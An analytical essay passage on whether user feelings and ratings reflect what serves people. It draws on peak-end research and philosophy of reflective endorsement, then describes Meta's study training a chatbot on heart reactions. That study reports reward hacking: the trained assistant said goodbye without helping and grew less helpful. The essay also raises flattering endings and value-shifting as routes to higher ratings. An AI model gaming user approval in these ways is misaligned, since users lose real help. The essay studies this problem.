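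None of these numbers depends on whether the advice was right. The caterer could have felt the same during the conversation even if her clients paid on the day and the frank assistant had invented the problem.

### Whether to trust the moment or the memory

Kahneman described the conflict as one between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which looks back and judges the episode. Both are the same person evaluating the episode in two ways, and the dispute is about which evaluation should count when they differ.

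The main argument for trusting momentary feelings is that memory discards so much. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of cyclists on a three-week tour of California, whose accounts during the trip were full of rain, exhaustion and dull companions. According to figures from the Association for Psychological Science, only 5% of the cyclists had expected to be disappointed and 61% said during the trip that they were, but as early as a week afterwards just 11% remembered being disappointed. If a miserable afternoon is bad for the person living through it, it is hard to see how forgetting it could change that.

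Kahneman and colleagues make the same argument about the cold-water trials. They call the preference for the long trial a mistake, because that trial adds pain and brings no benefit that any student mentioned. They also doubt that a student who had reached the 60-second mark would turn down a dry towel to keep his hand in slowly warming water.

One argument on the other side is that people choose by their memories. Wirtz and colleagues followed 41 students through their spring-break holidays. Two weeks before leaving, the students predicted how the holiday would go. During it, a hand-held computer prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt, and four weeks later they said how much they had enjoyed it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked, "Would you take this same vacation over again?" Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time were more likely to want to repeat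 it, but once the researchers accounted for remembered enjoyment, neither the students' earlier expectations nor their reports during the trip helped predict their answers.

The sample was small, and the students stated a wish for another trip rather than booking one. They also reported their memory of the trip and their wish only about a week apart, both long after the holiday, so anything that influenced one answer could have influenced the other. Still, memory predicted the wish better than the reports made during the trip did, even though those reports had a big advantage, since each student's score averaged dozens of them.

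A company has good reason to care about remembered experience, because it probably affects whether customers come back. But memory isn't necessarily the better guide to what was good for them, since the amnesiac with two toasters also chooses by what he remembers and keeps getting shocked.

A better argument is that a rating can reflect things that a momentary feeling doesn't, such as what the person was trying to do and whether it worked. In *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000), the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggests that people may give weight to peaks and endings because of what those moments mean to them. People learn how much they can bear from the worst moment of an ordeal, and at the end they know how things turned out. The caterer's final 4 came from reworking her figures, so she can reasonably give it extra weight. The last three minutes of the extended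 colonoscopy had no such meaning. Whether it is an error to give the ending extra weight therefore depends a lot on what happened in it.

The colonoscopy also raises a problem about consent, which Kahneman and colleagues leave open. Few patients would agree in advance to extra discomfort just to have a nicer memory of the procedure. Yet if patients who had tried both versions behaved like the students, they would prefer to repeat the longer one, and we normally respect a preference more when it comes from experience. An assistant could similarly add a few warm sentences to the end of poor advice. The user might well rate the conversation higher, but would probably object if someone explained what the sentences were for.

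In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman moved further from his early position. He asked readers to imagine a holiday after which they would lose all their photographs and drink a potion that erased their memories of it. Some people he discussed this with said they would not bother to go. He found this indifference to their own experience odd, but he also described his experiencing self as "like a stranger to me".

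Evidence about goals did more to change his mind. Among people who had said as students that being rich was very important to them, income made a large difference to how satisfied they were two decades later, but it made much less difference among those who had cared little about money. He concluded that a theory of wellbeing can't ignore either what people want or how they feel as they live. He went further in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, saying that he had been very interested in maximising experience but that people did not seem to be trying to do this; they wanted to be satisfied with themselves and their lives.

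People may be wrong to want this. Even if they are right, the conclusion offers only limited support for ratings of AI assistants. Satisfaction with a life reflects years of effort and its results. A score the caterer gives after a half-hour conversation has the weaknesses of memory without much of that perspective.

### What a rating is about

The caterer's roughly equal scores for the two assistants don't fit the peak-end rule, which predicts a higher score for the frank one. She was weighing one assistant's kindness against the other's usefulness, not trying to recall her feelings.

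A score alone doesn't show what the person was rating, and two users can give four stars for different reasons. They may be judging the reply, such as whether it was clear and answered the question, or the assistant more generally, including its speed, its manner or their past dealings with it. Some people may be reporting their mood, and a person who already knows what happened next may be rating the result.

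*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined conversations that a user and an outside judge had rated at least two points apart, and listed the reasons for the low scores. Of the users who had given the lower score, eight thought the replies were too short to be useful and three thought they were too long. Two complained that the replies were one-sided, two that the system was slow, and one that its tone was aggressive. A reader of the transcript could notice most of these problems, but wouldn't have experienced the delay.

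People can also be satisfied with a conversation despite poor replies. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 96% of relevant replies came from conversations that people found satisfactory overall, but so did 43% of irrelevant replies. Relevance mattered a great deal, but other things could sometimes make up for its absence.

Asking narrower questions helps. A developer could ask the caterer separately whether the assistant was pleasant, whether it told her something new and whether she intends to follow its advice. She can answer all of these on the day of the conversation, but she doesn't yet know whether the advice was sound.

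### Wording, mood, missing raters and loyalty

Small changes to a question can alter how closely the answer matches experience. In three of their four samples, Scharbert and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two questions after the four weeks of reports. Some people rated how far they agreed that they had felt happy over the past four weeks, and others estimated the average of their earlier answers. The estimates followed the actual averages more closely (a correlation of 0.74, against 0.58), and the single best or last moment had no significant effect on them. People overestimated their past anxiety with both questions, but the error was a little over half as large when they estimated an average.

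This fits Kahneman and colleagues' account of the cold-water experiment, in which many students knew which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge. If duration neglect is a matter of attention, a question can direct attention to what people would otherwise leave out. A developer who wants a rating of the whole conversation should ask for that explicitly, because users may answer "How was that?" from whatever comes to mind first.

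The classic evidence that mood biases ratings of life satisfaction has not held up well, though mood is the bias people most often suspect. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they telephoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people they called on rainy days, unless the interviewer mentioned the weather first. The finding became a standard example of how flimsy such judgements are. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine replications of mood experiments, with larger samples than the originals. Most showed no significant effect on life satisfaction, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than in the earlier work.

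These replications concern people's judgements of their lives, which they have had years to form. Someone rating an unfamiliar reply may be easier to sway. But moods unrelated to the assistant are less worrying for a developer, because good and bad days largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. Moods caused by the reply itself, however, can push ratings in one direction. For example, everyone who hears unwelcome news from the frank assistant is likely to be a bit annoyed, and that annoyance may lower their ratings.

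Another problem is that many people give no rating. Even in the colonoscopy trial, where staff approached each patient in person, 51 of 733 declined to take part, and they were older and less likely to have been to college than those who agreed. Voluntary online ratings are much more selective. In a 2009 study of Amazon product reviews, Nan Hu, Jie Zhang and Paul Pavlou found many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between, whereas most scores were middling in an experiment where everyone had to give a rating.

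The share of positive ratings can rise without the assistant improving for anyone if annoyed users rate it less often. Suppose 800 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the annoyed ones leave a rating, the developer receives 8 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so 44% are positive. If the annoyed users then become resigned and start closing the window instead, so that only 1% of them leave a rating, the developer receives 8 positive ratings and 2 negative ones, so 80% are positive.

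People also tend to remember their own choices favorably. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, participants chose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. When they later tried to remember which features belonged to which option, they attributed more of the good ones to the option they had chosen and more of the bad ones to the option they had rejected.

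People who rate several objects, choose between two of them and then rate them again usually rate the chosen one higher the second time. Researchers long took this to mean that choosing something makes people like it more. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that much of the increase could appear even if choosing changed nothing. A first rating is imprecise, and the choice reveals something about what the person already liked, so the second rating would tend to move toward the choice. Later experiments that allow for this still find an effect, but a smaller one.

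Expectations can have a similar effect. In the spring-break study, students who had predicted a better holiday tended to remember a better one than their reports during the trip would suggest.

The caterer stayed in her job, so she has a motive to think well of the assistant whose advice leaned towards staying. She rated it much higher three months later, perhaps partly because of the news about the other firm and partly because she wanted to believe she had decided well. If she had resigned and opened the business, the same motive would have led her to favour the encouraging assistant, at least until she ran out of money.

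## What a person would endorse on reflection

The caterer's delayed rating may have owed something to her wish to have decided well. Her reflective endorsement, by definition, would not. A developer who trains an assistant on feelings or ratings in the hope of serving its users is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. What serves a user is what she would endorse on reflection.
2. Her feelings or ratings rank replies roughly as that endorsement would.
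3. The ranking survives training on the signal.

If all three premises are true, training an assistant to raise the signal will make it serve users better. If premise 1 is false, the assistant could be bad for a user even if ratings matched her reflective judgement perfectly. Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 is true, because premise 2 is about the replies assistants write now, while premise 3 is about the replies they would write after training had pushed them towards high scores.

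### From informed desire to an ideal adviser

Thomas Hobbes thought that people call good whatever they desire. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), starts from this idea and finds it too simple. A man may want champagne even though he knows it will disagree with him, because he doesn't feel the ill effects in advance. He may also get exactly what he wanted and find it disappointing. Sidgwick therefore considers defining a person's good as what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and could fully imagine living through them.

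For the caterer, this means comparing more than the two options the assistants discussed. She could keep the job, resign with six months of savings, resign with an overdraft arranged, or cater only at weekends for a year. She would have to foresee how each would go, and imagine waiting ten weeks for a client's payment as vividly as she now imagines handing in her notice. Sidgwick found this definition intelligible, but thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

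In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea of informed desire into a rough procedure. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a desire is rational under his test if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information "in an ideally vivid way". Suppose the caterer dreads debt because her parents once went bankrupt. She could go over the facts repeatedly, including how small the overdraft is and how easily she could find another job. Under Brandt's test, her dread would be set aside if this would make it fade, but it would count if it would persist, even if her friends thought it excessive.

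Vivid facts can also weaken desires that have nothing wrong with them. Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1990 that someone who dwelt on the state of other people's insides might stop wanting to eat with them. Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that what "would" happen is still hypothetical, so the restriction doesn't bring the test any closer to the actual world.

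A fully informed person also has different needs from an uninformed one. The informed caterer wouldn't want a table showing when her clients pay, because she would already know, but the real caterer badly needs one. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, responds to this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means and ends, which turns A into A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

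Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, even knowing how little Lonnie will enjoy them. The caterer's adviser would likewise advise her as she is, taking into account her savings, nerves and dislike of paperwork. Even an adviser who would take risks herself might recommend a cautious start, because the caterer would be the one losing sleep over the risk.

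Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory starts from desires about desires. A person may want a particular desire to move her to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a page of teaching notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, quotes his description of a "wanton", someone who "does not care about his will" and acts on whichever desire is strongest. An unwilling addict does care, and takes the drug while wishing that his craving would not move him to act. According to notes from Pomona College, his will is not free on this theory because it isn't the will he wants to have.

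The caterer might find that she wants to stay in her job mainly because she fears her father's contempt, and wish that this fear didn't influence her. She might also keep returning to the comforting assistant in the evenings while wishing she didn't. A thumbs-up would record that she liked the conversation, but not that she wished she hadn't wanted it.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, not what is good for people, and his account needs an addition before it can serve as a test of good advice. A desire about a desire can rest on a mistake. Gary Watson also asked in 1975 why such desires should have any special authority, since they are only further desires. An assistant that can talk the caterer into wanting to resign can probably also talk her into wanting to be the kind of person who resigns. A definition of reflective endorsement therefore has to require that the person is informed and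 explicitly exclude manipulation.

### Whether endorsement makes something good or reveals it

If a person's good depends on her desires, it is unclear why we should consult the desires she would have on reflection instead of the ones she has. David Enoch raised this objection in 2005 using the example of a watch. We charge its battery and clean its mechanism because the time does not depend on the watch, which may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Enoch concludes that anyone who corrects a person's desires is treating her good as independent of those desires, which can only track it.

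Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information shows a person what she is choosing between. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will have her rinse her mouth between flavours. The tester need not believe that one flavour is objectively best, only that other tastes, such as toothpaste, interfere with tasting the ice cream. Similarly, if the caterer wants a business in which clients pay on the day, but her clients would really pay later, she hasn't yet formed a desire about the business she would actually own.

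This is a convincing defence of the demand for information, and it works fairly well for the demand for calm. It explains less well why manipulation should disqualify a desire when the manipulator has told no lies. An assistant could describe both options accurately but dwell on freedom every evening until security seemed contemptible to her. There would still be something wrong with how she came to want freedom, even though she knew what she was choosing.

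Developers don't have to settle this dispute to use the idea. An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, distinguishes a definition of what is valuable for someone from a method for finding it out. The essay discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Unlike a definition, which has to be right in every case, a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Premise 1 therefore has a strict version, in which endorsement is what makes someone well served, and a modest version, in which endorsement is good evidence that they are.

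### Can one mind hold all the information?

Nobody can know everything, so a caterer's mind would have to be altered before she could. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that there may be many ways to alter it, each leaving her with different desires. If so, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything.

In an earlier article, from 1994, Sobel raised another problem. People may have to live some lives before they can judge them, and living one can spoil their judgement of another. After ten years as her own boss, the caterer might be unable to feel what contentment in a salaried job is like. The LessWrong essay describes a remedy Sobel considers, in which the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts this would work, because remembering a life from such an odd position may be very unlike living it, and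 the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser who had known superb lives might even judge the real caterer better off dead, as a person with a brain injury might despair when comparing their life with the one they had before.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the difficulty is more fundamental than memory. Norlin (1995), reviewing the argument, contrasts two kinds of choice. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't give someone new tastes. But someone deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop, and it takes a certain character to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have too little character of her own to prefer one to the other.

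Rosati also doubts that a person must care what such an adviser wants. If the caterer lacked empathy, advice from an empathetic version of herself might not move her. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) offers one reply, which is to count a person's ideals among the things that move her. A caterer who is bad at noticing her friends' feelings but wants to be better at it would then have reason to listen.

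Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. The objections also apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing would avoid most of them. The LessWrong essay instead proposes that several versions of the person, developed along different paths, vote and bargain. No single mind would then have to hold the experience of every life, and voting and bargaining would give a way to settle disagreements between, say, the caterer at 35 and the caterer at 60. However, none of the voters would have lived every life, and they might still look down on the person they represent.

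Even a possible adviser needs a standard for deciding what to want for someone else. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who wants her uninformed self to convert too. Telling her to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting someone's wellbeing, which the theory was meant to explain. Shemmer suggests that the adviser should give only advice she could in principle justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. He still concludes that even the best form of the theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about wellbeing.

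These difficulties are serious for the strict version of premise 1, but much less so for the modest version when the question is small. To judge the two replies about her cash flow, the caterer needs perhaps a dozen facts about payment terms, overdrafts and her own costs, and she can keep those in mind without becoming a different person. The difficulties become serious again when a reply bears on what sort of person she will be.

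### Learning to approve of too little

Sidgwick noticed that a person may feel no regret and still have chosen badly. Some conduct changes people's desires so that they come to want their lesser good more than their greater one. We think a man is worse off if he never recovers from this change and lives out "the life of a contented pig". So Sidgwick asks what the person would want now, before the change.

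The best-known description of such changes is in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which uses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice that his preference has adapted to what he can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which can be sensible.

Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have adapted to hardship. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they were badly deprived and had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum described women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not regard their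 situation as unhealthy until they learned more about it from a government programme. They then began to protest and demand better services.

Informed-desire theories handle Nussbaum's example well because the women lacked information and changed their judgement when they got it. A woman who knows exactly how others live and believes she deserves less is a harder case. Her contentment doesn't come from ignorance, so more facts may not change it. Nussbaum responds by judging such lives against a list of things every person should be able to do and be, which brings her close to an objective-list theory.

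A list is risky too, because whoever applies it may overrule people who understand their own situation better. Serene Khader argued in 2011 that women who seem to accept deprivation are often making a trade, such as putting up with an unjust custom to keep their families' support. They might reject the custom at once if they had better options. Asking such a woman what she would choose if her options were different is therefore more informative than asking whether she approves of her situation.

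A user of an AI assistant can adapt in a milder way. If the caterer has only used an assistant that praises her plans, she may sincerely say she wants praise. Her approval would be better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection if she had also spent some weeks with an assistant that pointed out mistakes.

### Choices that create the person who approves

L. A. Paul argues that people can't evaluate some experiences beforehand, even if they have read everything about them. IAI's *Choosing the self we want to be* describes two ways becoming a parent may be transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person has to undergo it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes her and what she cares about. In Paul's best-known thought experiment, all your friends have become vampires and assure you that you would love it too. They may be right,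 but becoming vampires gave them their taste for that life.

Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her does not choose rationally, whichever way she decides. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, thinks this argument fails because a woman can rely on what parents tell her about the value of the experience, even if she can't imagine it. People can also generalise from what they know. Zimmerman (2020) gives the example of someone who has never eaten a yellow grape but liked the red and green ones, and so reasonably expects to like yellow ones too. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, also maintains that people can decide rationally whether to have a child.

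These replies are fairly persuasive about choice, particularly for the caterer, who can talk to other caterers and work a few weekends before she resigns. But premise 1 faces a different problem. Suppose she would come to value independence if she ran a business, and free evenings if she stayed in her job. Whichever she does, she will later be glad of it, and she will be right about what her life is like. Her later endorsement therefore doesn't rank the two lives, because she would endorse whichever one she had chosen. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* examines this kind of case and argues that a theory on which both desires and preferences settle what is good for us threatens to become incoherent.

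Sidgwick's "now" implies that the caterer as she is today, fully informed about both futures, should decide. This breaks the tie but favours her current values, and people often have good reason to outgrow those. Paul suggests that a person can choose in order to discover who she will become. The caterer could reasonably decide this way, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which reply served her. Worse, an assistant could earn users' later approval by changing their values, a possibility that researchers have since modelled formally.

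### Endorsing what is bad for oneself

A fully informed person under no outside influence might still endorse something bad for her. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that this is the man's good. Railton similarly holds that we can call a cruel desire immoral or a philistine one tasteless without denying that satisfying it is good for the person who has it. He suspects that denying this would make us "guilty of wishful thinking" about what human beings need. Someone who holds an objective-list theory will object that the grass-counter is missing things that make a life good whether or not he wants them.

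The objection from self-sacrifice is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on an objective list. Suppose the caterer, after full reflection, would keep a job she dislikes to pay for her brother's medical treatment. She endorses the assistant's help in planning this, even though keeping the job makes her own life worse. Sobel notes that theorists have long excluded some informed desires from a person's good to allow for such cases, but have struggled to say which ones to exclude.

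An assistant's developer may do better to accept the gap between endorsement and wellbeing. Serving someone can mean helping with what matters to her, including other people, and in that sense the caterer was well served even though her wellbeing fell. But a developer who aims at endorsement can't also claim to be maximising wellbeing.

If premise 1 is meant as a definition, it depends on contested answers to questions about deprivation, changing values and objective goods. The modest version is easier to defend, as long as the person judging knows what else was available and the assistant didn't produce the values she judges by.

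### Why ratings might follow endorsement at all

Railton also gives a reason to expect people's wants, and so perhaps their ratings, to move towards what they would endorse. As the story continues, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then buys a bottle of 7-Up because it is familiar, drinks several more, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. On later trips he reaches for clear drinks when he is unwell and comes to dislike milk at such times. Trial and error has brought his wants closer to his interests without any reflection, and he never learns that he was dehydrated.

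Railton thinks something like this must be common, since creatures guided by their wants would not have lasted long if experience never corrected those wants. He tentatively predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and will judge best where trial and error works well and no specialised knowledge is needed. But he warns that wants can differ from interests by any amount, and that someone can live a normal life without ever discovering some of her most basic interests.

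This is the strongest argument for premise 2, and it also suggests where to expect the premise to fail. A user who asks for a soup recipe cooks it that evening, and after twenty recipes she has a good idea of which replies deserve five stars. But a user resigns from a secure job perhaps once or twice in her life. She learns the result months later and never learns what would have happened if she had stayed, so she has had almost no chance to correct how she rates advice about resigning.

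The word "roughly" in premise 2 can hide this difference. Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of replies, 90 about everyday matters and 10 about major decisions. If the higher-rated reply is the one users would endorse in 80% of the everyday pairs and 40% of the others, the ratings are right in 76 of the 100. That overall rate seems respectable, but on the major decisions the ratings are less accurate than choosing at random.

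A person may also rate a reply highly without endorsing how it influenced her. The caterer could think that the encouraging reply was kind and well written, but on reflection object to having made a decision in the mood it put her in. Her ratings also cover only the replies she saw. Neither of her two assistants mentioned an overdraft, so her ratings could not show that a better reply was possible.

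### Two users who rely on an assistant

Two hypothetical users, Nadia and Ruth, have each used an assistant many times a day for a year. Both now give it the top rating and say they would make the same choice again. Nadia has handed over her invoices, travel bookings and routine emails. She saves about six hours a week and spends most of them with her daughter. Ruth began by asking the assistant to check important messages. It always found something to improve, and she gradually stopped trusting her own drafts, then her own opinions, and now asks it what to say to her sister.

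Neither Nadia nor Ruth is an unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense, since each is content with her wish to use the assistant. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that people's satisfaction with their lives counts as wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous. Nadia's satisfaction seems to meet both conditions, but there is reason to doubt that Ruth's meets either.

Part of the difference is how their preferences developed. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Nadia handed tasks to the assistant one at a time and kept the ones she enjoyed. If someone had shown Ruth, after four months, how many of her messages to her sister now went through the assistant, she might well have been alarmed and stopped. But an unplanned history isn't always bad. If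 Ruth had lost two jobs by sending rash emails, her distrust of her drafts would be accurate, and relying on the assistant for them might be a reasonable way to compensate for a real weakness.

So we need to know whether Ruth is right about what her life would be like without the assistant. Nadia can compare from experience, because she remembers doing her own invoices and had to do them again for a week when the service was down. Ruth is comparing her present life with an imagined one in which she keeps saying the wrong thing. To test this, she could answer twenty emails by herself and have colleagues compare them with twenty assisted ones without knowing which were which. If they saw no difference, her endorsement would rest on a false belief.

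Suppose instead that Ruth's own emails are clearly worse because she is out of practice after a year. Her belief is now true, and Railton's adviser, who takes her circumstances as they are, might tell her to keep using the assistant for the time being. But the assistant helped to create those circumstances, and Ruth could endorse relying on it now without endorsing how she came to need it. A developer who asked only whether she was glad to have the assistant would miss this difference.

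We can therefore also ask what each woman would have said beforehand. If someone had described the coming year accurately, Nadia would probably have agreed to it and Ruth would probably have been horrified. Their answers would be good evidence, but not conclusive either. A man who thinks opera is noise might refuse a course that would teach him to love it, and his refusal wouldn't show that the course would harm him. Nadia might also have refused out of a general dislike of machines and later been glad that she gave in.

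Before the year began, Ruth would have objected that she wanted to be able to talk to her own sister. If she still wants this, her top rating conflicts with her present values, and pointing this out may be enough to change the rating. If she no longer cares, and nothing she could learn would make her care, endorsement theories offer little further reason to object to her reliance on the assistant. An objective-list theorist can still say that she has lost something valuable. Anyone who rejects such lists has to either give more weight to what Ruth wanted a year ago or accept that the assistant has served her interests.

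### Observing something close to endorsement

A researcher can't interview the caterer's ideal adviser but can bring the caterer closer to that position. The caterer could rate both conversations on the day and again after living with the decision for a while. The researcher could then give her facts that neither assistant supplied, such as her clients' payment records and the cost of an overdraft, and ask again. After that, she could hear the best case against whichever reply she prefers and give another verdict a month later. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls use a similar sequence on public questions. A random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issue and questions experts, then gives its opinions again.

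If a user stops preferring a reply once she sees relevant facts, such as payment records, her preference depended on not knowing them. If she changes her mind after a night's sleep, the preference probably depended on her mood. If she can repeat the main objection accurately and still prefers the same reply, that is better evidence of endorsement than her first rating was, though people can also hold on to a view out of stubbornness.

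The procedure can distort what it is meant to measure. Railton notes that giving someone the information she needs to judge her interests may change her psychology, and that merely reflecting on preferences tends to affect the ones people express. In a 1993 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home and asked some of them to think about their reasons first. Those students tended to choose a different kind of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students were. Wilson and colleagues suggested that people who analyse their reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. A caterer who has to justify her verdict might similarly favour the reply with the clearest arithmetic and forget how much the other reply's kindness helped.

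Whoever chooses the facts and objections can also influence the result, which is especially worrying if the assistant being evaluated chooses them. A researcher could have people with opposing views prepare the material, randomise the order and check whether the final verdicts agree. If the caterer prefers the frank reply only when she hears the case for it last, her judgement is not yet settled.

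Stable ratings are not enough by themselves, because a person may keep giving the same rating only because they have never tried the alternative. Ruth, who has an assistant write her messages, might still give it the highest rating after a delay, after new information and after hearing every objection, because none of these shows her how well she would manage without it. Writing her own messages for two weeks might change her mind even if no argument could, or it might show that she was right to rely on the assistant.

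## Turning feelings and ratings into a training reward

Developers can't put every user through weeks of questions and trials, so they train on signals users already give, such as a tap on a button, a change of tone or a complaint in the next message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe in unusual detail how they did this with live users, training versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to collect more heart reactions.

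### From a heart to a score

A Meta AI user can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, an immediate rating of one message. To decide whether hearts were worth training on, Han and colleagues used a regression to test how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down were related to whether users were still active between days 8 and 14 after they first used the chatbot. The regression controlled for, among other things, how many prompts and image requests people had made on their first day. Hearts had the strongest positive relationship with staying active, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative relationship.

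Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in the million examples they assembled. Each example contains up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

The label 0 goes to replies that people disliked, replies they found excellent but didn't react to, and every reply sent to someone who has never discovered the heart. People who do give feedback may also be unusual. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback in *Constraining Participation*. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, although recruiting through online forums and a paid panel may explain some of that.

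Han and colleagues built the reward model from a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its score is p, the probability that a reply will get a heart. They trained it with the binary cross-entropy loss, which is −log(p) if the reply got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. For example, if the model gives a reply a 20% chance, the loss is 1.61 if the reply got a heart and 0.22 if it didn't. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small, so it learns to give high probabilities to the sorts of replies that got hearts. Because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training set than in real use, the probabilities are far too high for live conversations, but this doesn't change how replies rank against each other.

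On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart higher than a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart when an assistant refuses their request.

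They then used it as one of three reward models. They trained the other two, which scored helpfulness and safety, on comparisons by expert annotators. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The assistant, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

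### More hearts, and more goodbyes

Before training on the heart score, Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict what live users would do. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they averaged the score over the same 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. This is good evidence that the score can help screen new versions before release, but weaker evidence about what happens when a chatbot is trained on the score, because none of the ten had been trained directly for hearts.

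The live test of the three trained versions covered at least a million prompts each.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
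| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user may have sent many of them. The heart score rose more than the hearts did, by 18% and 33%.

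Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between the scores have meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest for any one reply, but it applies to every conversation, while the extra hearts come from about three replies in ten thousand.

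The trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tried to end conversations. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

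This happened because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this pattern correctly, but the goodbye had usually followed help that the user was grateful for, and the assistant could say goodbye without helping. It had learned to produce the pleasant endings that the peak-end rule favours, with no conversation beforehand.

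Han and colleagues limited the problem mainly by lowering the weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to reward the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that "bye" would earn points only where a user might reasonably expect it.

### Hearts, returning users and wellbeing

Hearts are correlated with users staying active, so they aren't random taps. Coming back takes time, so on a desire-satisfaction view, users' choice to return is some evidence that the assistant gives them what they want. But the correlation could exist even if hearts didn't cause anyone to return.

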